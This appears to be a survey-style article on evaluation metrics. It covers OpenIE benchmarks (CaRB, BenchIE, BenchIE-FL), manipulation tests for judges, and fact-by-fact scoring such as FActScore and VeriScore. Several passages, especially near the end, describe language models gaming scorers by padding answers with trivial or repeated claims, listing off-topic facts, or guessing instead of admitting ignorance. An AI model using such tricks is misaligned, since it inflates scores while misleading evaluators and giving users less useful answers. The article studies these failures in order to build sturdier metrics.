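Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. It calculates how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance on the questions it can't answer correctly. Leading models differ widely on this measure, so frequent guessing is evidently avoidable. The differences don't show whether right-or-wrong grading caused the guessing, and a model that seldom guesses may also decline questions it would have got right.

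### Scorers for systems that respond to them

Researchers usually test a metric by checking whether it agrees with human ratings of ordinary outputs. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, call this statistical alignment. They argue that a metric also needs strategic alignment, meaning that a system can't raise its score by changing a text without adding relevant information, and loses points if it removes information.

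They tested this by altering peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Some changes degraded the text, for example by deleting every other sentence, and a metric failed such a test if its score did not fall significantly. Other changes were manipulations, such as adding empty filler, rephrasing the text or exaggerating its claims, and a metric failed these tests if its score rose significantly. The table compares three language-model judges with three metrics that estimate how much information a text shares with a reference.

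| Metric | Correlation with human ratings of summaries | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.45 | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.40 | 5 | 20 |
| GEM | 0.14 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| New statement-level metric | 0.21 | 3 | 0 |

The new metric splits the reference into single statements, and a language model checks whether the text supports each one. The model then does the same with statements from the reference for an unrelated task, and the metric subtracts the second result from the first. Generic filler tends to support both sets equally, so it gains nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as an ordinary judge but none when it did the checking within this metric, so the improvement comes from the method, not from a better model.

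The method relies on the data-processing inequality, which implies that rewriting a text without new information about the task can't increase the information the text shares with the reference. The metric only estimates that shared information, so the guarantee is approximate. If the average estimate is never off by more than ε, a manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2ε. Nobody knows how large ε is for texts that a system might produce to exploit the metric.

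The perfect record on manipulations should be read with caution. A metric with very noisy scores will seldom show a significant increase, so it can pass these tests by being insensitive. TVD-MI passed all 30 but also missed 15 of the 37 degradations, which suggests that its record is partly due to insensitivity. The statement-level metric missed only three, so insensitivity is less likely to explain its result. However, it is much worse than the judges at predicting human ratings, and some rephrased texts may really have been easier to read. Xu and colleagues also used a fixed list of manipulations, and they recommend future tests in which an opponent searches for new ones.

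Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, use a mathematical model to study the choice of test tasks. In the model, an evaluator wants a system that does well on everything people need but knows only some of those tasks. A developer sees how the evaluation will work and builds whatever system will score best. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve anything outside it.

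If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private collection, the developer has to prepare for every task that might come up. This can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, if the developer believes they might be in the collection. The loss to society is then at most 4B times the distance between the developer's expectations and what people need, where B is the largest possible difference in score on one task.

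Repeated testing leaks information about the hidden tasks. If the evaluator reveals k of N tasks in each of t rounds, the upper limit on the loss grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N). With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, this limit reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after a hundred. With 32 revealed per round, it reaches 44% after ten. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each score noisier, because its variance is roughly proportional to 1/k.

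The evaluator can recover by finding neglected tasks, for instance through users' complaints, and adding them to the collection. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and an evaluator who knew tasks for only four of eight skills. The loss peaked and then shrank when the evaluator added neglected tasks, but otherwise kept growing. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the collection slowly.

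The argument for secrecy depends on what developers believe. A developer who correctly guesses what the evaluator doesn't check can neglect it, even when the evaluator keeps it secret. Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to audit. Léchelle and colleagues could expose the faults of OIE2016 because its code and gold triples were public. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring code and a sample of tasks and keep the rest private.

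Keeping the test sentences private would not by itself stop a system from fitting a matching rule. Truong and colleagues define a task broadly, as any instrument that measures performance, so the same sentences scored by two different functions can count as two tasks. By their argument, choosing at random among several scoring functions would give developers less reason to fit any one of them.

### Telling drift from progress

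A score can rise because the system has improved, because it fits the scorer better, or both. The comparisons below help separate these two causes.

| Comparison | Suggests drift | Suggests progress |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same outputs with another matching rule | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Use a gold set made by different annotators | The gain appears only where the style matches the training data | The gain appears on both gold sets |
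| Retrain the older system on the new training data | It catches up on this gold set only | It catches up on several gold sets, or the new system stays ahead |
| Have people judge outputs at several levels of optimisation | The metric rises while human ratings level off or fall | Both rise |
| Count wrong answers and refusals separately | Wrong answers replace refusals | Correct answers increase and wrong ones don't |

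The retraining comparison is underused. In Pei and colleagues' experiment, changing only the training set moved the average CaRB score by ten points, from 41.2 to 51.3. DiffIE beat the previous best score on the one-to-one version of CaRB by 0.4 points. A new system with new training data can easily gain that much from the data alone.

The most direct test for systems that rerank or use reinforcement learning is to have people judge outputs from several levels of optimisation. For a reranking system, developers can save the output chosen from 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates and have people rate a sample of each blind. If the ratings peak at 16, the system should stop there, even if the metric keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, developers can compare saved checkpoints in the same way.

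The easiest precaution is to reserve one scorer that nobody uses during development, just as developers reserve test sentences. It should differ in kind from the others, since two scorers that count shared words can be wrong in the same way. The reserved scorer becomes less useful the more developers consult it, because if they check it after every change and keep the versions that score higher, they are selecting by that score too.

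## Building a benchmark that lists every acceptable form of each fact

A scorer that counts shared words needs only one gold wording per fact, but it gives credit to wrong answers that contain the right words. The alternative is to list every acceptable wording, as BenchIE does for OpenIE. Its gold set consists of fact synsets, each of which groups all the acceptable triples for one fact. An output is correct only if it is identical to one of those triples, so a correct output is marked wrong if the annotators left out its wording.

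### Right and wrong answers about Senator Mitchell

Gashteovski and colleagues illustrate the problem with scoring by shared words using the sentence "Sen. Mitchell is confident he has sufficient votes to block such a measure ...". CaRB has only one gold triple for this sentence, with "Sen. Mitchell" as the subject, "is confident he has" as the relation and the remaining ten words as the object. The four outputs below have the same subject and relation and differ only in the object.

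| Object of the output | CaRB precision | CaRB recall | BenchIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0 |
| sufficient actions | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| sufficient procedural actions | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0 |
| sufficient votes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

CaRB gives all four triples perfect precision because each of their words is in the right slot of the gold triple. Their recall therefore depends only on how many of the gold triple's 16 words they contain. The false triple about procedural actions contains nine and the true one about votes contains eight, so the false one gets the higher F1, 0.72 against 0.67.

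BenchIE's annotators found four facts in the sentence: the senator is confident, he is confident of having enough votes, the votes are to block a measure, and the blocking involves procedural actions. They accepted either "he" or "Sen. Mitchell" as the subject, made "such" and "a" optional, and let the relation end in more than one place. Their eight patterns expand to 46 different triples, four to 16 for each fact.

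### How two annotators made the lists

Two experts annotated 300 CaRB sentences in three rounds. In the first, they worked separately, writing down every triple with a verb in its relation and grouping the triples that stated the same fact. In the second, they went through CaRB's gold triples and added any correct ones they had missed. In the third, they did the same with the output of the extractors they were about to compare. The last two rounds added very few triples.

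The work took each annotator about 80 hours, or 16 minutes per sentence. At that pace, annotating all 1,282 CaRB sentences would take each annotator about 340 hours. The finished gold set has 136,357 acceptable triples in 1,350 synsets, whereas CaRB has 783 gold triples for the sentences in that set.

*AnnIE* (Friedrich, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2021) describes the annotation tool that made it practical to list 136,357 triples without typing each one. The tool displays each word of a sentence as a button and highlights the verbs. The annotator picks the words for each slot, marks some of them as optional, and adds the triple to an existing synset or starts a new one. The tool then generates every version of the triple with and without the optional words. A pattern with three optional words produces eight triples, some of which contain phrases that no extractor would produce, such as "block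 such measure".

The total is therefore a poor guide to how thorough the annotators were, and it is easy to confuse with other counts. *KGCQual* (2026), which uses BenchIE to test a new quality measure, reports that BenchIE has 3,307 gold triples, or 11 per sentence, which may be the number of patterns before expansion. The number of facts, 1,350, is the more useful measure of size because it is the denominator of recall.

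Friedrich and colleagues also describe versions in German, Chinese, Japanese, Galician and Arabic. Native speakers translated the sentences (only the first 100 for Arabic), and one annotator per language listed the facts. Multi2OIE, trained on English, had an F1 of 0.13 in Chinese and zero in Japanese. Exact matching gives zero to an extractor that gets every fact wrong, but also to one that gets the facts right and always puts some particle in a different slot, so the Japanese score can't be interpreted without checking the output. Friedrich and colleagues call for more work on defining the task in Japanese.

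### Scoring one sentence in full

Gashteovski and colleagues include the whole gold set for one sentence in the instructions published with their code. The sentence is about a man who "served as the first Prime Minister of Australia" and later "became a founding justice of the High Court of Australia". The annotators found five facts in it and wrote ten patterns, which expand to 92 triples.

| Fact | One acceptable wording | Acceptable triples |
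|---|---|---|
| 1 | (He; served as; Prime Minister) | 16 |
| 2 | (He; served as Prime Minister of; Australia) | 8 |
| 3 | (He; became; a justice) | 20 |
| 4 | (He; became a justice of; the High Court) | 32 |
| 5 | (He; became a justice of the High Court of; Australia) | 16 |

Articles, "first" and "founding" are optional, and the preposition before the object can go in either slot. Suppose an extractor outputs these five triples:

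| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| (He; served as; the first Prime Minister of Australia) | Finds fact 1 |
| (He; served as; Prime Minister) | Repeats fact 1 |
| (He; became; a founding justice) | Finds fact 3 |
| (He; became a founding justice of; the High Court) | Finds fact 4 |
| (He; became a founding justice of; Australia) | Matches nothing |

BenchIE counts facts for some purposes and outputs for others:

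- True positives are the synsets that at least one output matches. Here there are three.
- False negatives are the synsets that no output matches. Here there are two.
- False positives are the outputs that match no synset. Here there is one.

Precision is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, recall is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. For the whole benchmark, the scorer adds up the counts from all 300 sentences before dividing.

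Precision here differs slightly from the share of outputs that are correct, which would be four out of five, or 0.80. The repeated triple about the prime minister doesn't affect the score, because the scorer ignores extra correct wordings of a fact but counts each wrong wording as a separate error. If the extractor had instead repeated its mistake, as (He; became founding justice of; Australia), the scorer would have counted a second false positive, and precision and F1 would both have fallen to 0.60.

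This asymmetry penalises extractors that state everything twice. Suppose an extractor proposes 100 facts, 60 of them right, and the gold set has 150. With one wording for each fact, its F1 is 0.48. With two wordings for each, it makes the same claims but has 80 false positives instead of 40, and its F1 falls to 0.41. Someone with an accurate extractor could still exploit the scoring by having it state each fact in several ways, because one wording may match when the annotators forgot another.

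The published scores are precise enough to recover the counts behind them. ClausIE found 345 of the 1,350 facts and produced 341 triples that matched nothing. MinIE found 375 facts and produced 499 unmatched triples, so its F1 is almost the same as ClausIE's. Stanford's extractor found 212 facts and produced 1,701 unmatched triples, but you can't tell from its score how many of these repeat the same mistakes in different words.

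### Variants for different uses

Users of triples don't all need the same thing, so Gashteovski and colleagues made three variants of the benchmark.

The entity variant, BenchIE-E, keeps only triples whose subject and object are both entities. It excludes (Sen. Mitchell; is; confident) because "confident" is not an entity. This variant suits someone filling a knowledge graph.

The concatenation variant, BenchIE-C, joins the three slots into one string before matching. The standard benchmark rejects (He served; as; Prime Minister), but BenchIE-C accepts it because its joined string matches that of an acceptable triple. This variant suits applications, such as search, that treat a triple as a short piece of text. OIE2016's code also ignores slots, but it counts words in any order, while BenchIE-C requires the exact string.

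The minimality variant, BenchIE-M, accepts only triples without optional words. For example, it accepts (He; served as; Prime Minister) but rejects (He; served as; the first Prime Minister of Australia). If an extractor scores low only on this variant, that suggests its triples are right but too long.

Narrowing a benchmark can leave very little to score. Friedrich and colleagues used AnnIE to build a separate set of facts that link two named entities from 300 *New York Times* sentences, only 156 of which contain such a fact. They kept only the output triples whose subject and object contained entities from the gold triples, since the extractors weren't built for this task. On the 150 sentences with exactly two names, ClausIE had four triples left, three of them correct, for a precision of 0.75. Friedrich and colleagues advise caution with these results. The filter also removes wrong triples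 about other entities, so precision after filtering is a poor measure of the output a user would see.

### How complete the lists are

Lamarche and Langlais checked a random 50 of the 300 sentences and found five kinds of fault in the gold set. The effects in the last column follow from the scoring rule.

| Fault | Sentences affected (of 50) | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | 26 | An extractor that finds it gets an error |
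| A fact is false | 15 | An extractor that leaves it out loses recall |
| A fact is irrelevant | 32 | An extractor that leaves it out loses recall |
| Two synsets state one fact | 28 | The fact can count twice |
| One synset mixes different facts | 15 | Finding one of them counts as finding all |

(Their text puts irrelevant and false facts each at about a third of the sentences, but 32 out of 50 is nearly two thirds.)

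The prime minister sentence is one of their examples of a repeated fact. Facts 3 and 4 each have a wording that makes the man a founding justice of the High Court, and these wordings differ only in where the relation ends. Another sentence shows the opposite fault. It says that an organisation deals with fraud relating to direct taxes, indirect taxes, tax credits, drug smuggling and money laundering. BenchIE puts all five into one synset, so an extractor that finds only drug smuggling gets as much credit as one that finds all five.

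Whether a fact is missing depends partly on what the benchmark is supposed to contain. BenchIE's annotators listed facts whose relation appears in the sentence. Lamarche and Langlais also want facts whose relation is only implied, such as (Marc's own label; is; Frazzy Frog Music) from a sentence that mentions "Marc's own label, Frazzy Frog Music". They say that many of the missing facts are of this kind and that the annotators overlooked others.

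A later check on a subset of the 50 sentences suggests that inferred facts account for much of the difference between the annotations. The new annotation had 139 facts and BenchIE's had 119. Without 22 inferred facts that couldn't be stated in the words of the sentence, the new one had 117. The two may still differ in which facts they include, because the new annotation also drops facts considered false or repeated. But for someone who wants only explicitly stated facts, "26 of 50" is not a measure of how often BenchIE's annotators were careless.

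Lamarche and Langlais also found a more serious problem with exact matching. They looked at the output of ReVerb, IMoJIE, OpenIE6 and CompactIE for the same 50 sentences, and in 26 of them at least one valid triple should have matched a listed fact but did not. Some of these disagreements may come from a different standard, because they accept an output that merges two facts.

This is hard to reconcile with the report that BenchIE's annotators found very few omissions when they checked extractor output. The choice of extractors may explain part of the discrepancy. Of the four that Lamarche and Langlais examined, only OpenIE6 is in BenchIE's published comparison. The annotators had no reason to look for wordings typical of ReVerb or IMoJIE, and CompactIE didn't exist yet. Lamarche and Langlais don't break down the rejected triples by extractor, so their figures can't show whether this explanation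 is right.

If the annotators leave out an acceptable wording, an extractor that produces it gets both a false positive and a false negative. In the worked example, forgetting the High Court wording would have lowered F1 for the sentence from 0.67 to 0.44. Over the whole benchmark, one forgotten wording lowers F1 by about 0.1 percentage points for an extractor with ClausIE's counts.

That is small, but so are some of the reported differences between systems. DiffIE, for example, is less than half a point ahead of ClausIE on BenchIE. Fedorov and Malykh trained DiffIE ten times, and nine of the ten versions beat ClausIE, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Their test accounts for variation between training runs but assumes the gold set is complete. Three or four missing wordings would change a score by as much as the whole difference. Since BenchIE's annotators checked ClausIE's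 output and could not have checked DiffIE's, any such omissions are more likely to have lowered DiffIE's score.

### Re-annotating the same sentences

Lamarche and Langlais's BenchIE-FL replaces BenchIE's gold set and matching rule. Lamarche annotated all 300 sentences again with AnnIE. The new gold set has 1,798 facts, up from 1,354 by their count (the original BenchIE paper reports 1,350). It lists an average of three wordings per fact instead of six, and the wordings average 10.6 words instead of 12.5.

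Much of the change comes from two rules. Every triple must be minimal, so "The group was created in 2020 by three people" yields three facts: that the group was created, when, and by whom. Every relation must also be complete, so no word in the object may change the relation's meaning. (Tokyo's population; is over; 13 millions) is acceptable, but (Tokyo's population; is; over 13 millions) is not, because "over" belongs to the relation.

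BenchIE-FL is stricter than BenchIE in one respect, even though its matching rule is looser. For an album called *My Classical Way*, BenchIE accepts (My Classical Way; was released; on 21 September 2010). Under the rules Lamarche and Langlais describe, BenchIE-FL rejects it because the preposition has to be in the relation. They require this because a relation such as "was released on" makes sense by itself in a database. But BenchIE's generous lists were meant to keep annotators' preferences about prepositions from affecting the score, and this rule reintroduces such a preference. An extractor that habitually leaves prepositions in the object will score lower on BenchIE-FL even if everything it extracts is true.

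The whole gold set depends on one person's judgement, which Lamarche and Langlais acknowledge as a limitation. They asked two experienced researchers, one from outside the project, to check a sample without knowing which benchmark each set of annotations came from. They report that, for almost every type of error, both checkers found more than twice as many errors in BenchIE as in BenchIE-FL. Their table doesn't support this, because only one of the six comparisons shows more than double, and one checker found sentences with non-minimal triples more often in BenchIE-FL (16) than in BenchIE (9).

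Swapping the two middle columns of the table would make the figures fit the text. The counts would then range from 3 to 9 for BenchIE-FL and from 9 to 18 for BenchIE, with BenchIE worse in every comparison. The columns are probably mislabelled, but until someone confirms this, the check is weak evidence for the new annotation.

Automatic searches of all 300 sentences give firmer support. Lamarche and Langlais found identical wordings in different synsets in 135 sentences of BenchIE and 5 of BenchIE-FL. They also searched for synsets in which the subject and relation stay the same but the object changes, which may mean that the synset mixes different facts. They found such synsets in 55 sentences of BenchIE and 26 of BenchIE-FL, and estimate that about half of the BenchIE cases are real errors. These searches take minutes to write and are worth running before publishing any set of synsets.

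### A looser matching rule and how to test it

Because BenchIE-FL doesn't try to list every wording, it needs a rule that tolerates small differences. Lamarche and Langlais ran seven extractors on the 50 sentences and decided by hand which fact, if any, each output should match. They then looked for simple rules that would reproduce these decisions, and settled on three additions to exact matching:

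- **Alternative formulations.** If an output joins two gold facts with "and", or with a relation equivalent to "is", the program removes one half and tries again. (He; is; Canadian and a musician) can match the gold triple (He; is; Canadian).
- **Level of detail.** An output may divide its words between the slots differently from the gold triple if its relation and one of its arguments also appear in another gold fact. (Alex; broadcasts; Music on a website) matches (Alex; broadcasts Music on; a website) because (Alex; broadcasts; Music) is in the gold set too.
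- **Punctuation.** The program ignores punctuation and capital letters.

An output that merges two facts gets credit for only one of them. With the gold triples from the earlier examples, (I; ate; an apple and an orange) gets an F1 of 0.67, the same as the apple triple alone. The two halves of the wrongly split talks triple match nothing, so they score zero. None of the four word-counting rules ranked this incoherent split so clearly last.

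The next table gives each rule's F1 in reproducing the manual decisions. Accuracy would be useless here because 96.8% of the 9,400 pairs of outputs and gold facts don't match, so a program that always returned "no match" would be 96.8% accurate.

| Matching rule | F1 |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.83 |
| With alternative formulations | 0.87 |
| With level of detail | 0.87 |
| With both | 0.96 |
| With both, ignoring punctuation | 0.97 |

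The exact matching in the first row uses BenchIE-FL's gold set, whose short lists were never meant for exact matching, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.97 doesn't compare BenchIE-FL with BenchIE. If exact matching makes no false matches, 0.83 means that it missed about 29% of the valid matches. Exact matching against BenchIE's own lists, which are twice as long per fact, might have missed fewer.

Lamarche and Langlais also tested the rules on the same 50 sentences they had used to develop them, so 0.97 is probably too high for the other 250 sentences. The overestimate may be small, because three simple rules have little room to overfit, but Lamarche and Langlais report that a matching program they trained on these matching decisions worked poorly on pairs it hadn't seen. Labelling the matches for another 50 sentences, without changing the rules, would show how large the overestimate is and take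 far less work than annotating the benchmark did.

### Where language models can help

Language models can now do parts of this work, and recent projects use them to propose facts, check facts and match outputs to facts.

The simplest way to collect candidate facts is to take them from the systems being compared. *Zero-Shot Open-Schema Entity Structure Discovery* (2025) pooled the triples from all the methods it compared, most of them prompted language models, and used the ones that experts in each subject accepted as the gold set. This is the pooling method from search research, and a more extreme version of BenchIE's last round of annotation. Recall is then relative to the pool. If the pool has 200 valid triples and a system found 120, its recall is 0.60. If a new system adds 50 more valid triples, the old system's recall falls to 0.48 although its output hasn't changed.

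*EMERGE* (2025), a benchmark for updating knowledge graphs from passages of text, uses a language model to flag triples that the text doesn't support, and people validate the model's decisions. The model is told to judge whether each triple can be "directly or indirectly" inferred from the text. A synset benchmark would need a narrower instruction, because a model could reasonably infer (McGill; trains; pianists) from a sentence that calls someone a McGill-trained pianist, and BenchIE-FL's guidelines exclude that triple as too large a generalisation.

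A model can also direct people to the likely errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) does this for two datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas. The model labels each formula correct, incorrect or unsure, and corrects those it labels incorrect. People then concentrate on the doubtful cases. For fact synsets, the model could compare a sentence with its listed facts and name any that are missing. People should still review a random sample of the cases it passes, because it may miss what the annotators missed.

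*TripleGrader* (2026) leaves the whole decision to human annotators, who use the platform to grade, discuss and revise extracted triples. It supports grades on a scale such as 0 to 10, so annotators can record that a triple is partly correct. A fact-level benchmark would have to convert these grades to yes or no, and the cut-off should be fixed before anyone sees which systems it favours.

Using a model for matching could save the most effort, since a matcher that compares meaning wouldn't need 46 triples for one sentence. Related tasks also need this kind of matching. *Beyond Exact Match* (2024) used language models as judges to rescore 14 models on 10 datasets for event extraction, which identifies events and their participants. It found that exact matching had underestimated the performance of the systems in general and language models in particular.

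*Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) applies the idea to triples. A program measures how many character changes would turn each output triple into each gold triple and finds the best overall one-to-one pairing. Llama 3.1-70B then decides whether the two triples in each pair mean the same thing, and it agreed with people 95% of the time. The pairing is the weak point because it relies on spelling. (Ulm; is the birthplace of; Einstein) may be paired with another triple about Ulm, so the model never compares it with (Einstein; was born in; Ulm). The 95% agreement rate wouldn't reveal this error because it covers only the pairs the model was given.

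A language-model matcher also brings back the problems of language-model judges, such as accepting empty answers, and its decisions may change when its developer updates it. It is safer to score by exact matching and use the model only to help maintain the lists. The model checks the outputs that exact matching rejected and nominates those that seem to restate a listed fact or state a new one. People then decide which nominations to accept and add the accepted wordings to the synsets. The scorer then gives the same result on every run, and each decision is visible in the gold set, where others can dispute it. The nominating model should not come from the same family as an extractor under test, because it may favor that extractor's phrasing and nominate more of its triples.

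## Checking long answers fact by fact

A fact synset can list every acceptable wording because one sentence states only a few facts. Nobody could write such a list for an open question such as "Who was Mary I of England?", since good answers can include different facts. Evaluators instead either split the answer into single claims and check each against a source, which measures precision, or list the facts a good answer needs and check which appear, which measures recall.

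### Checking every claim an answer makes

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people and scored each biography in three steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
2. Check each statement against Wikipedia.
3. Divide the number of supported statements by the total.

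A model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding requests it declined. When people checked the facts, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%.

For example, an answer about an invented businesswoman might read, "Anna Berg was born in Oslo in 1950. She founded a shipping company and sold it in 1990." The answer makes four claims: her birthplace, her birth year, the founding of the company and its sale in 1990. If the source confirms the birthplace and the founding but gives 1952 for the birth and 1995 for the sale, two claims are supported and the score is 0.50.

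SAFE, a 2024 successor, replaces Wikipedia with Google searches. It also rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, and drops those it considers irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, go further and extract only claims that a source could confirm or refute, which leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. SAFE and VeriScore both add a recall term. With S supported claims out of C:

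- precision P = S / C
- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to a set of questions, so a model's score depends partly on how many claims the other models make. *HalluLens* (2025) cites F1 scores for GPT-4 Turbo that fall from 95.0 with K at 64 to 66.4 with K at 178.

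Most claims marked "unsupported" are unconfirmed, and few are shown to be false. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. The score therefore depends on the evidence used for checking as well as the answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rechecked claims from biographies against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for methods that produce long answers, and their ranking changed.

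### Listing what a good answer must contain

One form of the second approach is the pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004 for judging summaries. Several people summarise the same text, and annotators identify the units of content in these model summaries. *Artemis* (2020) gives the example "Two men were indicted", which another summary might word as "Court indicted two men". Each unit's weight is the number of model summaries that contain it.

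According to *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018), a new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the largest total possible with that many units. If the four units in a pyramid have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a summary with the first and last units scores (4 + 1)/(4 + 3) = 0.71.

The evaluation series TREC had introduced a similar method a year earlier, in 2003, for questions that need long answers. Its assessors list "nuggets", facts that an answer either contains or doesn't, and mark each as vital or merely worthwhile. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated this for TREC's 2024 track on systems that search for documents and write an answer from them:

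1. A language model picks out the passages relevant to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads them and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets.
3. It labels each nugget vital or "okay", and the program keeps the 20 most important.
4. For each answer, it marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

The main score is the fraction of vital nuggets that are fully supported. Pradeep and colleagues print five of the nuggets for a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, with GPT-4o's marks for one answer.

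| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Yes |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Yes |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly |

On these five, the answer scores 2/4 = 0.50. Pradeep and colleagues also print five nuggets from a list that a human assessor had edited. Only one of those is vital, and the answer contains it, so the same answer would score 1.00 on them. The full lists are longer, so neither figure is the real score, but they show how much the score can depend on who writes the list.

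### Gaining points without a better answer

The Anna Berg answer shows how common tricks affect each score. In the table, K is 4, and the required facts are her birthplace, the shipping company, its sale in 1995 and a later post as a minister.

| Answer | Share of claims supported | F1@4 | Share of required facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adds four trivial truths, such as "She is a person" | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
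| Restates the founding as three overlapping claims | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gives only her birthplace | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Adds nine more guesses at the year of sale, one of them right | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The recall term in F1@K penalises saying little, but it rewards padding even more. Scoring against the list of required facts doesn't reward padding, but it also doesn't penalise wrong guesses, which is one reason to limit the length of answers, as TREC did at 400 words. The original pyramid score doesn't penalise saying little, so a summary that contains only the heaviest unit scores 4/4.

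In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested padding on a real scorer by training two small models to write biographies full of either trivial claims or repetitions of easy ones. The last column shows the score after their proposed fix.

| Model and style | FActScore | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
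| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a model from 2019, has far less factual knowledge than Mistral-7B, yet it scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. Trivial claims also raised Mistral's score on SAFE from 61.7% to 84.8%. Newer models wouldn't remove this weakness, because the trivial claims are true and the problem is that the scoring counts them.

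The repair, also called CORE, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It gives more informative claims more weight, using −log P, where P is the probability that the claim is true given only trivial facts about the subject. A claim that would be true of 90% of people weighs 0.11, while one true of 1% weighs 4.6. CORE drops claims that follow from the trivial facts and selects the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another.

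This also catches a system that states every alternative. If a text asserts that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting the statement gives two claims, one of them true. CORE instead keeps the improbable combined claim, which is false, so the text scores zero.

On medical questions, however, CORE lowered the SAFE score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and Jiang and colleagues had no human ratings to show which figure was more accurate. They had also trained their cheating models to exploit the old score, so the test doesn't show how well CORE would work against a model trained to exploit CORE.

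The scorer itself can also cause fine splitting. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House into four claims, so the statement counts four times if it is true: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Three people compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

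Splitting an answer into too few claims also inflates scores. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a checker often accepted a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it.

Recent methods try to control the size of claims. *TriQua* (2026) writes each claim as a triple with any qualifiers attached, so a qualified fact stays in one piece. *EAVer* (2026) compares the checker's claims with a gold list and lowers the checker's score for unmatched extra claims. *VetScore* (2026), which weights claims about animal health by risk, reports faulty splits, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 inspected text segments. Even a sound method may split the same answer differently on a second run. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two scoring runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

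### What happens when a model trains on the score

Jiang and colleagues set out to cheat. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, wanted more truthful answers and ran into some of the same problems. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with VeriScore checking its claims. With F supported claims out of T, the full reward was:

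F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge preferred the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. Leaving terms out shows what each one does. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
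| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision wrote the least useful answers. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by less than two points and made the answers better than the original model's. But the problem returned when the reward for detail was large.

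Training for precision alone didn't make this model say less, probably because of the "+ 1" in the first term. Chen and colleagues included it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that one correct claim scores only 0.5, while 50 score 0.98. The model did say less after an earlier stage, in which they sampled ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

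No humans judged these answers, so the win rates are only as reliable as GPT-4o's judgements. GPT-4o was at least a different model from the judge used in training.

Part of the problem is that the automatic version of FActScore checks only whether each claim is true, not whether it is relevant. The people who checked claims for FActScore could mark them irrelevant, and the published scores count irrelevant claims as failures. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* restored a relevance check, the precision of methods that write long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a more varied set of questions.

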